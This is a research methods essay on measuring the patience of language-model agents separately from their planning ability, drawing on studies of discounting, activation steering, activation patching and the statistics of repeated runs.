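Abels and colleagues treat discounting, one-step planning and lapses as parts of an agent's behavior, and use "preferences" only for the utility function. They therefore try to separate social and environmental preferences from everything else, including patience. Using the equation to measure patience is harder because it requires separating δ from ω.

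Bayesian inference estimates all the parameters together, starting from a prior, which states how plausible each value is before seeing the data. If a set of parameter values gives the agent's actual choice a 30% chance, that choice multiplies the set's plausibility by 0.3. After thousands of choices, the sets that predicted the agent's behavior well have most of the total plausibility. The priors favor an agent that plans fully and cares about later rounds, but they allow exceptions. Their averages are 0.8 for δ and 0.2 for ω. Estimates close to both averages might mean only that the choices contained little information.

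### Why the data may not separate them

One-step planning has the same effect as a discount factor of 0, so if ω is 1, the agent's choices contain no information about δ. When ω is below 1, many combinations of δ and ω can fit the same choice. For example, consider a choice between 10 tokens now and 16 in three steps, and suppose again that the log odds of waiting rise by 0.5 for each token by which waiting looks better. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 that always plans fully waits in 29% of runs. So does an agent with a factor of 0.9 that looks only one step ahead 59% of the time, and a perfectly patient agent that does so 70% of the time.

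Running this one choice thousands of times would measure the 29% very accurately but wouldn't favor any of the three explanations. Varying the choice helps to distinguish them.

| Later payoff | δ = 0.8, always plans fully | δ = 1, one step ahead 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens in three steps | 29% | 29% |
| 16 tokens in one step | 80% | 29% |
| 20 tokens in three steps | 53% | 30% |

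*How often each agent waits, against 10 tokens for taking.*

A shorter delay makes the later tokens more attractive to the discounter, but the other agent still considers only the current step's payoff on most decisions. The payoff-size tests described earlier use the same logic.

If the data don't include this kind of variation, the prior determines which explanation seems more likely. Abels and colleagues' priors are symmetrical, in that a discount factor of 0.8 is as far from perfect patience as an ω of 0.2 is from perfect planning. But discounting compounds over three steps, so a modest drop in δ reduces waiting as much as a large rise in ω. Their priors therefore give the impatient agent in the table about 19 times as much weight as the patient one. An experimenter with only the 16-token choice at three steps would probably conclude that the agent was impatient, even though the choices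 support both explanations equally.

The equation is also limited because it includes no lookahead depth between one step and the whole game. With ω at 0, a discount factor between 0.79 and 0.85 exactly reproduces the choices that the patient agent with a lookahead depth of 2 made in the first token task. A researcher using the equation would therefore mistake a patient agent for an impatient one, and more choices of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. A better equation for this purpose would include a separate possibility for each lookahead depth.

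### What the three games can reveal

Abels and colleagues had language models play three games, each with one scripted partner. In the public goods game, contributing a token gives the two players more than one token in total, but returns less than one to the contributor. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of their money if their combined contribution is too small. In the common-pool game, they draw on a shared stock that can run out. Each player gets 10 new tokens every round and chooses a number from 0 to 10. The prompt explains the rule the partner will follow.

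The agents were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. For each game, the researchers generated 500 scenarios with different payoffs, partners and lengths. Every language model and persona played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, for 1,400 plays per game. Repeating a scenario helps estimate how random an agent's choices are.

Some of these scenarios are informative about both patience and planning. Suppose a partner in the public goods game copies whatever the agent contributed in the previous round, and each contributed token returns 0.6 to each player. Contributing a token loses the agent 0.4 now and gains it 0.6 in the next round. A selfish agent that plans fully should contribute if its discount factor is above 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Returns range from 0.525 to 0.975 across the scenarios, so this cutoff ranges from 0.90 down to 0.03. The agent will contribute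 in the scenarios where the cutoff is below its discount factor, whereas a selfish one-step planner will never contribute.

Many other scenarios provide little or no information about δ or ω. If the partner always contributes the same amount, a selfish agent's contribution has no effect on what it earns later, so neither parameter affects its choice. The games also last only one to five rounds. If the five lengths are equally common, a third of all decisions are in a final round, with no later rounds to consider, and only 40% have more than one round still to come. A five-round game can't distinguish an agent that looks five steps ahead from one that looks 50 steps ahead.

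The researchers also have to estimate how selfish an agent is. An agent that contributes to a copying partner may do so to gain in the next round, or because it wants the partner to have more tokens. One that contributes nothing may discount the future, plan only one step ahead or not care about the partner. Abels and colleagues point out this ambiguity and write that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

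They instead tested the method by hiding a quarter of the scenarios at a time, fitting the equation to the rest, and predicting the choices in the hidden ones. The equation predicted these choices better than an optimal planner did, whether the planner's preferences came from the persona prompt or were estimated from the choices. It also did better than a version that kept the prompt's preferences fixed and fitted only the behavioral parameters, so the agents seem to have departed from their instructions.

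That last comparison is the most relevant here, but it changes too much at once. The optimal planner doesn't discount, use one-step lookahead, repeat itself or lapse, and it almost always picks the best action. Allowing for ordinary randomness might account for most of the improvement. To test whether discounting matters, researchers would have to fix δ at 1 and leave everything else free. They could test planning the same way by fixing ω at 0. Abels and colleagues note that their equation allows these comparisons, but they don't report them.

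They also don't report the fitted values of δ and ω for any language model. Nor do they report a recovery test, in which researchers simulate agents with known parameters, fit the equation to the simulated choices and check that the fitted values match the known ones. Their results therefore support using the equation to predict choices, but they aren't evidence that any of the three language models is patient or impatient.

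The same caution applies to their tests across games. An equation fitted to one game usually predicted the choices in another at least as accurately as an optimal planner with the intended preferences did. Equations fitted to the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for other games. But Abels and colleagues transferred all the parameters together, so the estimates could still predict well if the one for δ was too low and the one for ω offset the error.

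### Using the final round

A player in the final round of a game has nothing left to plan for and no later payoff to discount. Abels and colleagues used this to check whether the preferences language models express in questionnaires match the preferences they show in play. They gave each model 15 tests, ten established and five new, about sharing money, equality and the environment, and fitted the same utility function to the answers.

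On the questionnaires, all three language models, when given no persona, seemed to value a token for somebody else about as much as a token for themselves, and they gave the environment a high weight. In the games, their estimated concern for the partner was close to zero, and they gave the environment less weight. Poor planning could in principle have caused the difference, because only the games required planning.

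The researchers therefore used the questionnaire answers to predict only final-round choices. In all three games, all three language models still kept more for themselves than predicted. Weak planning and impatience can't explain this gap, because no rounds follow the final one. Losing count of the rounds is also an unlikely explanation in the public goods game, because an agent that expected another round with a partner that copied its choices would have had more reason to contribute.

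Habit could still play a part. An agent that contributed little in the fourth round may contribute little in the fifth because it tends to repeat its choices, and the equation fitted to the questionnaires has no repetition parameter. The one-round games are a cleaner comparison because they have no earlier round to repeat.

The gap concerns social and environmental preferences and isn't evidence about patience, which final rounds can't measure. But final rounds can help an experimenter measure patience in earlier rounds, because they show what an agent wants when the future doesn't matter. An agent that contributes to a copying partner in early rounds and gives nothing in the last one was probably investing. If it still contributes in the last round, it probably cares about the partner, and its earlier contributions are weaker evidence of how it weighs the future. Once the experimenter has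 determined the social preferences from the final rounds, there are fewer unknowns to estimate from the earlier ones, although δ and ω may still be hard to separate.

### Earlier models of biased planners

Researchers estimated preferences and biases together long before they studied language models this way. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) modeled a person walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. The person discounts hyperbolically, and may or may not foresee how this will affect later choices. Someone who doesn't foresee it takes the shortest route to the vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in, while someone who does takes a longer route to avoid the donuts.

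The route and the destination are therefore both evidence. In one example, the person ends up at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. Under a model without this kind of inconsistency, the person prefers donuts and the cafe visit is noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% chance that the person prefers the cafe. That chance is higher if random choices are assumed to be less likely, so the conclusion again depends partly on the prior.

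They also let the person have false beliefs. If a noodle shop on the longer route has closed, a person who takes that route may be avoiding donuts, or may be heading for the noodle shop without knowing it has closed. The model keeps both explanations and infers what each implies about the person's tastes. However, everyone in these examples plans all the way to the end. The model can weigh discounting against false beliefs, but it would have to attribute short lookahead to another cause.

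A wrong assumption about the planner can lead to a silly conclusion about what someone wants. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an analyst who assumes hyperbolic discounting may decide that the student enjoys writing through the night.

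Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such assumptions by having a neural network learn how an agent plans. Their simulated agents included hyperbolic discounters and a planner that considered only nearby rewards. In one version of the method, they first trained the network on tasks in which they knew what the agent wanted, so any departure from the best action had to come from the agent's planning. They then kept the learned planner fixed and used it to infer what the agent wanted in new tasks.

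Even with this help, learning the planner worked less well than using an exact model of a rational agent, though that model was slightly wrong. Learning did better than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned so imprecisely that its errors outweighed this gain. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle ground between learning everything and assuming everything. For an experiment on patience, a short list of exact planners with different lookahead depths would fit this advice because the experimenter can calculate what each one would do.

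Once researchers know an agent's bias, its mistakes can help them infer its preferences. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a person standing near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their choice doesn't reveal their preference. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so researchers can tell which one they want.

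### Adding runs with a known objective

Shah and colleagues' idea of starting with known rewards applies directly to the token task, where the stated-objective condition provides them. If the agent complies, δ is 1 in those runs, so the experimenter can estimate ω from them. Using the same ω for the open-objective runs leaves only δ to estimate. In practice, the experimenter can fit both conditions at once, with one ω for both and a separate δ for the open condition.

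Suppose three agents each wait for the 16 tokens in 29% of open runs. Their behavior in the stated-objective condition leads to very different conclusions about them.

| Waits, total stated | Waits, objective open | Estimated ω | Estimated δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29% | 0 | 0.80 |
| 62% | 29% | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| 29% | 29% | 0.70 | 1 |

*Calculated for a three-step delay, with the same sensitivity to value as before.*

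Only the stated-objective runs distinguish these agents, showing that one is impatient, one is perfectly patient but plans badly, and one has some of each problem. These estimates assume that the agent follows the instruction and that it plans equally well in both conditions. As the previous sections explained, neither assumption is certain, so the experimenter should check both before sharing ω between conditions.

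Longer tasks would also help, and Abels and colleagues suggest longer interactions for future work. Such tasks would be most useful if the experimenter could vary the delay, the later payoff and the number of decisions separately. Using several tasks that all make waiting less attractive in the same way adds little. A task that makes waiting more attractive to a discounter but not to a shallow planner may distinguish impatience from shallow planning.

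Before running any language model, an experimenter can check whether a design is good enough by simulating agents with different combinations of patience and planning, having them make every choice in the planned experiment, and fitting the equation to the results. The simulated agents should include some that the equation doesn't describe, such as the patient agent with a lookahead depth of 2. If the fit gives that agent a discount factor of 0.8, the experiment can't support a claim about patience, no matter how many times the experimenter repeats it.

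## Changing planning ability and patience one at a time

Joint estimation separates patience from planning by varying the task. An experimenter can also vary the agent, by changing how well it plans or how much it cares about later payoffs. If the two are separate, giving the agent more time to reason should improve its planning without changing its discount factor. Making it more patient should raise the discount factor but not affect how well it plans. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

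### What each change should leave alone

Better planning can change an agent's choices without changing its patience. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 overlooks the third room in half of its runs, and the experimenter then gives it enough reasoning time to always find the room. It still takes 10 tokens rather than wait for 16, because the 16 are worth only 8.19 to it after discounting. But it now always waits for 24 tokens, which are worth 12.29.

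| Agent | Later payoff | Waits before | Waits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.8 | 16 tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Discount factor 0.8 | 24 tokens | 50% | 100% |
| Discount factor 1 | 16 tokens | 50% | 100% |
| Discount factor 1 | 24 tokens | 50% | 100% |

*Rates of waiting before and after a change that makes the agent always find the third room, against 10 tokens for taking.*

An experimenter who offered only the 24 tokens would see no difference between the two agents and might conclude that extra reasoning had made both more patient. With both payoffs, the first agent's choices after the change imply a discount factor between about 0.75 and 0.85, so its preference is visible once the planning errors are gone. The experimenter should therefore use several payoffs and compare estimated discount factors before and after the change, rather than the overall rate of waiting.

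The double test also needs a measure of planning, such as the agent's score when the prompt states the objective. The experimenter first checks that each change had its intended effect. More reasoning must raise the planning score, and the preference change must move the open choices. The important results are then the side effects, which have four possible outcomes.

| Does more ability change measured patience? | Does more patience change the planning score? | Likely reading |
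|---|---|---|
| No | No | The measures are separate, and any remaining short-sightedness looks like a preference |
| Yes | No | Poor planning was distorting measured patience |
| No | Yes | The preference change affected general performance, or the planning test rewards patience |
| Yes | Yes | Neither change is selective, or planning and patience share a process |

A planning test can unintentionally reward patience. The block-building task described earlier may do this, because careful measuring uses up steps before it brings any benefit.

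A "no" in the table also requires enough data. With 200 runs per condition and an agent that waits about half the time, a difference of less than 10 percentage points could easily be chance. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a side effect would matter and do enough runs to detect it.

### More reasoning, better tools and larger models

Varying the amount of written reasoning is the most convenient way to change planning ability, because the model's weights stay the same. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, made this comparison early on. They asked models, in 22 languages, to choose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number after a further delay of one month to three years. The larger number grew with the delay at annual interest rates from 5% to 200%.

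GPT-4 chose the later payment in 16% of cases when it had to answer immediately and in 34.5% when the prompt told it to think step by step. Its estimated discount rate fell from roughly 170–220% a year to 120–150%, which means that the value of a token a year away rose from 31–37% of a token now to 40–45%. Its choices also responded more strongly to the interest rate, as we would expect if reasoning had improved its calculation.

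But reasoning also changed what the model considered. In its written answers, GPT-4 discussed urgent needs, other investments and the risk of waiting, and it discussed risk more as the delay grew. These considerations can make a choice more or less patient, whether or not the model calculates any better. Goli and Singh had no condition with a stated objective, so their result shows that measured patience depends on reasoning but not why it does.

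GPT-3.5 chose the later payment about 22% of the time, and this rate hardly changed whether the annual interest rate was 5% or 200%. When both payments had the same date, its choices did respond to the amounts. This comparison works like an atemporal mirror and rules out a general inability to compare two numbers. Goli and Singh conclude that the model ranked options by date first and considered amounts only when the dates were equal. The model may equally have stopped processing the amounts once the question contained two dates, which would be a failure of attention. Under either explanation, no ordinary discount rate describes its choices. These models are from 2023, and their discount rates are no guide to those of current models.

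Rios-Sialer and colleagues provide newer evidence, although from small models. Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B more biased toward the present but made Qwen3-8B more patient. Reasoning could still have a consistent effect on planning despite these opposite shifts. If it removes errors, each model should move toward its own underlying preference, and the two preferences may differ. Reasoning may also have introduced different considerations in each model. Repeating the comparison with a discount rate stated in the prompt would show whether reasoning made both models more accurate.

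Tools can also improve planning by letting an agent simulate its options or do arithmetic reliably. But if each call to a simulator takes up a step in a patience experiment, an impatient agent may refuse to use it, and its planning will appear not to have improved. The experimenter can avoid this by running the simulation automatically and showing the agent the result. A calculator that returns present values is worse, because it has a built-in discount rate that an agent will adopt if it trusts the calculator. A safer tool shows only which payoffs arrive and when.

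Changing model size is the least selective of these methods. A larger model usually plans better, but its developers may also have trained it on different data or with different feedback, either of which could alter its preferences. In the 27-item money questionnaire that Rios-Sialer and colleagues used, the estimated discount rate k was 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0016 for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.013 for the human control group. The daily rate k comes from the hyperbolic formula given earlier, which divides a payment D days away by 1 + kD.

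At these rates, $100 a year away is worth about $52 to the smaller model, $63 to the larger one and $17 to a typical person in the control group. The Claude and Gemini models in the same comparison are much more capable, but their estimated rate was also 0.0016, the same as the larger model's, so these results don't establish that patience grows with size. Twenty-seven questions can distinguish only a limited number of rates, so models with the same estimate may still differ in patience.

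### Steering a model toward the long term

For the other half of the double test, the experimenter has to change how much weight the agent gives later payoffs. The experimenter can do this by assigning the agent a role in the prompt. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the persona of a heroin user, its estimated k rose from 0.0025 to 0.0041, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.0016 to 0.0025. However, a model playing a role may also imitate the poor planning it associates with that role.

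Steering avoids the role by changing the model's internal activations directly. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* applies it to Qwen3-32B, with written reasoning switched off. The researchers took 400 questions and paired each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about a project roadmap, one answer concerned what the team could deliver in 30 days and the other concerned its position in ten years. They fed the model each answer and recorded its activations. They then subtracted the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones:

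direction = average(long-term) − average(short-term)

Adding this direction while the model writes should push it toward the long term, and subtracting it should push the model toward the short term. The researchers tested the direction on answers they had not used to derive it. It correctly classified up to 96% of those that mentioned times explicitly and up to 77% of those that only implied them.

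On new questions of the same kind, the unsteered model chose the long-term answer 77% of the time. Steering at one layer lowered this to 34% with the strongest push toward the short term and raised it to 93% with the strongest push toward the long term. Random directions of the same size changed the rate by at most 5.6 percentage points.

The researchers then tested the direction on advice about money, which they had not used to find it. A user asked whether to take a dollar amount now or a larger one after a delay of between one hour and ten years. The researchers estimated how many times larger the later amount had to be before the model recommended waiting.

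| Steering | Multiple needed to wait | Recommended waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Toward the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

*Results for the strongest steering at layer 40 of 64. The multiple is a geometric mean over 12 delays.*

The effect was greatest at long delays. When steered toward the short term, the model recommended the immediate money even over a sum 100 times larger in ten years. Steering in random directions again had smaller effects, and their sign didn't consistently match the sign of the steering.

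This is good evidence that the direction influences choices over time, but the effect may not be purely a change in patience. An adviser applying 5% annual interest to the same delays would require a multiple of about 1.1, almost exactly what the model required when steered toward the long term. The unsteered model's 2.67 corresponds to a rate of roughly 74% a year. Steering may therefore have made the model either more patient or more competent as a financial adviser. Adding a required interest rate to the prompt, as in the *EconEvals* competency test, would help separate the two. If steering changed only the default preference, the model should still follow the stated rate.

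The researchers also measured planning with the TravelPlanner benchmark. The model wrote itineraries for 180 trips, with transport, meals, accommodation and attractions for each day. The score was the share of common-sense checks that the itineraries passed. A moderate push toward the long term raised this score, and a push toward the short term lowered it. The strongest push toward the long term also lowered it, probably because a change that large disrupts the model's writing in general.

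A change meant to alter preference therefore also changed planning performance. The benchmark asks for a complete plan that satisfies the constraints, so valuing later money more shouldn't improve the result. One explanation is that the direction contains more than patience. The researchers note that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract, strategic and preventive, and a push toward that kind of writing could directly improve an itinerary. Another is that a model pushed toward the short term neglects the later days of a trip. The overall score can't distinguish these explanations, but counting errors by day would. The researchers used random directions as a control only in the choice tasks, so some of the gain may not be specific to this direction.

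At the strongest long-term setting, the model was very willing to wait for money but planned trips worse than it did with moderate steering. This is weak evidence that planning and measured patience are separate, since a large enough disturbance can damage any ability. A better test would use weaker steering, which is less likely to disrupt the model, and try each strength with Qwen3-32B's written reasoning turned on and off. If reasoning improves the itineraries without changing the multiple needed to wait, and weak steering changes the multiple without changing the itineraries, the two measures are probably separate in this model.

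### Finding the preference inside the model

A more precise intervention would change only the parts of the model that produce the preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for these parts in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts, copied one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run's choice moved toward the first's. If it did, that component helped cause the difference between the two choices.

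The components with the largest effects were in the middle and upper layers. The most important was a layer 24 attention component, which moves information from one part of the text to another. Other methods identified much the same region. A simple classifier predicted whether an answer was short-term or long-term most accurately from layer 26, with 99.2% accuracy, but steering the preference worked best at layers 19 to 22. Changing a layer that predicts patience therefore won't necessarily change patience.

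A comparison between prompts with and without deadlines is particularly relevant to the double test. In 57 pairs of prompts, both prompts gave a deadline, so the model had to work out what it could achieve in time. In another 10 pairs, neither prompt gave one, so the model used its default preference. Patching had strong effects across many components when there were deadlines, but narrower effects, mainly from attention at layers 21 and 22, when there were none. The default preference may therefore depend on fewer parts of the model than reasoning about a deadline. If so, an experimenter might be able to disrupt the reasoning without changing the preference.

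Ten pairs are too few to establish this. It is also unclear how much of a preference the model had, because the paper describes its default choices in one place as stable when the options change order and in another as sensitive to position. The same layers contain information unrelated to time, including how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far. The direction for reliability is at right angles to the one for time preference, so it might be possible to change one without the other. Testing that would require steering along each direction and measuring both patience and accuracy.

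### When planning and patience rise together

Changing an agent is harder than comparing many agents to see whether the better planners are also more patient. In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) ran 35 language models through seven psychology experiments, including a series of choices between sooner and later money and a planning exercise called the two-step task. Their data could support such a comparison.

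In the two-step task, an agent picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's planet 30% of the time. The agent then trades with an alien, who may give it treasure. Suppose the agent boards the ship for planet Y, lands on planet X instead and finds treasure. An agent that repeats whatever worked will board the ship for Y again. A model-based agent, which uses its knowledge of the routes, will switch to the ship for X because that ship is more likely to take it back to the treasure.

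Among the models tested, all now obsolete, larger ones made more model-based choices. Reasoning prompts also increased model-based choices in the five models that Coda-Forno and colleagues tested with them. Telling the models to break the problem into steps raised the measure of model-based choice by about 65%, and telling them to identify the general principles first raised it by about 119%. Discounting varied widely across models. LLaMA-2-70 and one of Google's models looked short-sighted, GPT-4 discounted much as people do, and the early Claude models were far-sighted.

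Even a strong correlation between the planning and patience measures would be hard to interpret, because both have limitations. In this version of the two-step task, model-based agents earn no more treasure on average than agents that repeat choices that worked, so the planning measure reflects how an agent chooses, not how successfully it plans. The discounting score comes from a single run of at most 13 questions per model.

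People who make more model-based choices in this task also tend to pick larger, later payments more often. The link is modest and can disappear if researchers measure patience with a fitted discount rate instead of counting patient choices. This is possibly because a fitted rate combines two habits, deliberating about the options and leaning toward one of them from the start, and only deliberation is associated with planning.

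Experiments also provide evidence that the way people process a choice affects their patience. Reeck, Wall and Johnson (2017), in *Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice*, hid the two amounts and two dates behind boxes that opened when a participant moved the mouse over them. Participants who mostly compared one amount with the other and one date with the other were more patient than those who mostly read the amount and date of one option before turning to the next.

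In a second experiment, Reeck and colleagues randomly assigned 207 people to one of these styles by adding a one-second delay to the mouse movements they wanted to discourage. For people nudged toward direct comparison, $1,000 in a month was worth $820 today, compared with $725 for the others. Only six people guessed what the researchers had changed. Because assignment was random, the style of search caused the difference, even though the task required no lookahead. People who compared directly also made their patient choices faster, so the gain didn't come from longer deliberation. An experimenter can try something similar with a language model by listing both amounts and then both dates in half of the prompts, and describing one complete option at a time in the other half.

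A correlation between planning ability and patience has at least three possible explanations. Both may depend on the same process, such as imagining later outcomes in detail. Planning errors may distort the measure of patience. Or training may have changed both, for example if developers reward a model for solving long tasks and for giving prudent financial advice.

Contamination alone could produce a perfect correlation between planning ability and measured patience. If five fully patient models found the third room in 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of runs, they would wait for the 16 tokens at the same rates. The better planners would look more patient even though all five have a discount factor of 1. The three explanations predict different results in further tests.

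| Explanation | Correlation when every payoff and date is listed and the arithmetic is easy | More reasoning for a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared process | Remains | Changes planning and patience |
| Contaminated measurement | Disappears | Changes apparent patience only where the agent was making errors |
| Training changed both | Remains | Changes planning but not patience |

More than one explanation may be true of the same models, in which case the results will be mixed. Still, the second test is more informative than adding more models to the correlation, because it changes a single model's reasoning while keeping its training the same.

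Training can change a model's patience without much change in its performance. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-70 with its chat version, which developers had trained further on conversations and human feedback. The two performed similarly across the tasks, but in the money choices the original looked short-sighted and the chat version looked far-sighted. This looks like a change in preference without a change in ability. However, the extra training also changed the model's attitude to risk, and a less risk-averse model may choose to wait more often.

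## Running the checks in order and reporting the result

Before reporting how patient an agent is, an experimenter has to rule out the other explanations for its choices. The order matters, because each check relies on the ones before it. The study below is an example with invented results.

The agent can take 10 tokens at the start or walk three steps to a room that holds 20. Both routes last three steps, so taking the 10 doesn't end the task sooner. Every prompt guarantees the tokens and requires the agent to list, before choosing, how many tokens each route leads to and when. The open prompt adds that there is no required way to weigh sooner against later tokens. Each condition has 200 runs, each in a new conversation.

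| Check | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction reading | Pick which of two finished runs scored higher under the stated rule | Correct in 98% |
| Horizon belief | Say how many steps remain | Correct in 97% |
| Stated objective | Only the final total counts | Waits in 96% |
| Stated objective | Tokens lose half their value with each step | Waits in 3% |
| Payoff size | Objective open, 20 tokens later | Waits in 30% |
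| Payoff size | Objective open, 24 tokens later | Waits in 50% |
| Payoff size | Objective open, 100 tokens later | Waits in 95% |

*Invented data, with 200 runs per row.*

### Why the checks come in this order

Instruction reading comes first because we can't judge an agent's planning from its choices if it misread the scoring rule. Horizon belief comes next, because an agent that thinks only two steps remain is right to take the 10 even if it wants the largest total. Once the agent has passed both checks, a failure under the stated objective suggests weak lookahead or disobedience. The effect of payoff size is easier to interpret after that, since an agent may ignore a larger payoff for any of these reasons. The discount factor comes last because its estimate includes the effect of every error the experimenter hasn't ruled out.

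Lin (2025) similarly argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that researchers need a measure that works before they can design a good experiment around it, although they may have to go back and fix the measure after seeing later results. If the agent in the token study fails the horizon check, the experimenter should rewrite the prompt and rerun everything that uses it.

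This order applies to interpreting the results. After a small pilot of the early checks, the experimenter can collect all the runs in random order.

### Comparing the open and stated runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p measured over n independent runs:

standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

The standard error is 3.2 percentage points for the open rate of 30% and 1.4 for the stated-total rate of 96%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.5 points. The gap is therefore 66 points, give or take about 7 (two standard errors).

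The agent took the 10 tokens in 70% of open runs but in 4% of stated-total runs. If it planned equally well in both, poor planning accounts for about 4 of the 70 percentage points. The 3% in the other stated condition shows that the agent doesn't walk on whenever the prompt mentions a score.

The stated-total runs are also evidence against doubt about payment. If doubt alone explained the open choices, a patient agent would have to put the chance of the task continuing at only about 0.75 per step. It would then value the 20 tokens at 8.3, so it should usually take the 10 even when maximizing its total.

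Suppose the agent had waited in 30% of open runs and 35% of stated-total runs. The 5-point difference has a standard error of about 4.7, so the true difference could plausibly be from −4 to 14 points. More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that the agent took the 10 in about two-thirds of the runs where waiting was correct. The experimenter hasn't shown that the agent is competent, or that it is incompetent, since it may have ignored the instruction.

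### Estimating the discount factor

In the original results, the agent waits more often as the later payoff grows, and almost always for 100 tokens. It must therefore be taking the third room into account. At 24 tokens it waits half the time, so it values them about as much as 10 tokens now:

24 × δ³ = 10, so δ ≈ 0.75

The 50% rate is accurate to about 7 percentage points. Between 20 and 24 tokens, the rate rose by 5 points per token, so an error of 7 points corresponds to about 1.4 tokens. The agent's true point of indifference is therefore probably between 22.6 and 25.4 tokens, which gives a discount factor between 0.73 and 0.76.

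That range covers only sampling error, and it assumes that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step. An agent with a present-bias factor β of 0.42 and no further discounting would make the same choices at this delay. The experimenter should add one-step and two-step delays before reporting a factor "per step". At one step, the agent with a constant factor of 0.75 values 20 tokens at 15 and waits, while the present-biased agent values them at 8.3 and takes the 10.

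### Choosing the competence threshold first

Experimenters should choose the threshold for the stated-total rate in advance, based on the smallest effect they would report. Otherwise, if they see a rate of 88%, they may be tempted to decide that 85% was good enough. Suppose they would call an agent impatient only if it fell at least 20 percentage points short of always waiting in the open condition. If planning errors may account for at most half of that shortfall, the agent must wait in at least 90% of stated-total runs. With 200 runs, they need an observed rate of about 94% to be reasonably sure that the true rate is above 90%, and the invented agent meets this requirement.

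Fish and colleagues also hold that an agent's choices can be interpreted as preferences only if the agent is competent at the task, and they cite earlier work in which language models had to pass a "competence test". In one case, only models that could find the most profitable price on their own went on to a pricing experiment with several agents. Fish and colleagues describe scores of 0.90 or more as high, but 0.90 isn't a suitable threshold for every task, since greedy rules also scored that high in their worker-assignment test.

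Language-model runs are cheap, so an experimenter could try twenty prompts and report only the one with the largest gap. Lin recommends registering the plan publicly twice, once for developing the checks and again before the main experiment. For the token study, the second registration should specify the main comparison (open against stated total, with 20 tokens), the threshold, the number of runs and the stopping rule. The report should also disclose the prompts the experimenter abandoned.

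### When 200 runs are worth fewer

The standard errors so far assume that the runs are independent. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated answers to one prompt in new conversations may be independent draws from a model's possible outputs, but they are not like answers from different people. Two hundred runs of a single prompt can show how one model responds to that prompt, but to make a claim about the token task in general, the experimenter has to vary the wording and the description of the rooms. Runs that share a wording will then tend to agree, so they can't be treated as independent.

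*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that counting such runs as independent doesn't change the estimate but makes its interval too narrow, which is easy to miss. *GYROval* (2026) gives a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per wording and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a wording. With ten wordings, 20 runs of each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. The 200 runs then provide as much information as 69 independent runs, and standard errors grow by a factor of 1.7. If each condition has its own wordings, the standard error of the 66-point gap rises from 3.5 to 6.0. The gap is still clear.

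A hundred wordings with two runs each would give as much information as 182 independent runs, so it's better to write more wordings than to run a few many times. Using the same wordings in both conditions also helps, because the experimenter can compare the conditions one wording at a time. Corrections of this kind are unreliable with few groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50.

On three benchmarks, Miller found that standard errors corrected for grouping were between 1.1 and 3 times as large as uncorrected ones. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which ran 15 tasks five times each, intervals that ignored the grouping should typically have been about 1.5 times as wide.

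Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get more consistent results, because this changes the behavior being measured. An agent that waits in 30% of runs at the normal setting might take the 10 every time at a temperature of zero. Lin warns that some research software saves replies and returns the same one whenever the prompt is identical, so 200 runs could produce only one independent reply.

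### Dropping the agents that fail

Dropping the agents that fail a check and estimating patience from the rest can bias the estimate. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that selecting participants by something the experiment may have changed can produce bias of any size in either direction.

In one experiment, participants read about a Colorado judge, and half also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This information lowered support for keeping her on the court by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But among participants who afterward rated her politics as close to their own, it appeared to raise support by 0.26. The information had made her seem more conservative, so this second comparison was between different kinds of people, because those who felt close to her after reading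 it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without it.

Dropping agents from the token study can cause a similar problem. Suppose that, of 200 agents, 100 plan well and wait in 30% of open runs. The other 100 never look as far as the third room; 50 of them always walk on out of habit, and 50 always take the 10. When only the total counts, walking on is correct, so the 50 habitual walkers pass the check. Dropping the agents that fail leaves 150 that wait in 53% of open runs on average, although the competent ones wait in only 30%. The habitual walkers would fail the condition in which tokens lose half their value.

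Dropping hard items can also make an agent look more patient than it is. An agent with a discount factor of 0.6 values 20 tokens at 12 if they arrive after one step, 7.2 after two and 4.3 after three. If it makes mistakes in the longer corridors under a stated objective, and the experimenter drops those corridors, only the one-step choice remains, where the agent always waits and so looks perfectly patient.

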